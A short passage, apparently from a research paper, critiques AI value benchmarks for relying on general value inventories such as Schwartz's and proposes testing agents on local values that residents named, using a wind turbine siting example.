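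Most of the situational tests take their values from general lists, so they can't show whether a model has overlooked a local value. The value-action test uses Schwartz's 56 items, the study of web agents draws mainly on his theory, and Agent-ValueBench relies on 28 existing psychological inventories. ContextAdapt gives its values different meanings in different professions, but it too starts with three familiar value names. An agent could do well on all of these tests without considering how a turbine affects the view. To test for local values, researchers could build the conflicts from values that residents named in their comments, such as landscape preservation and energy independence. They could also give the agent a plan that mentions neither value and see whether the agent raises them.
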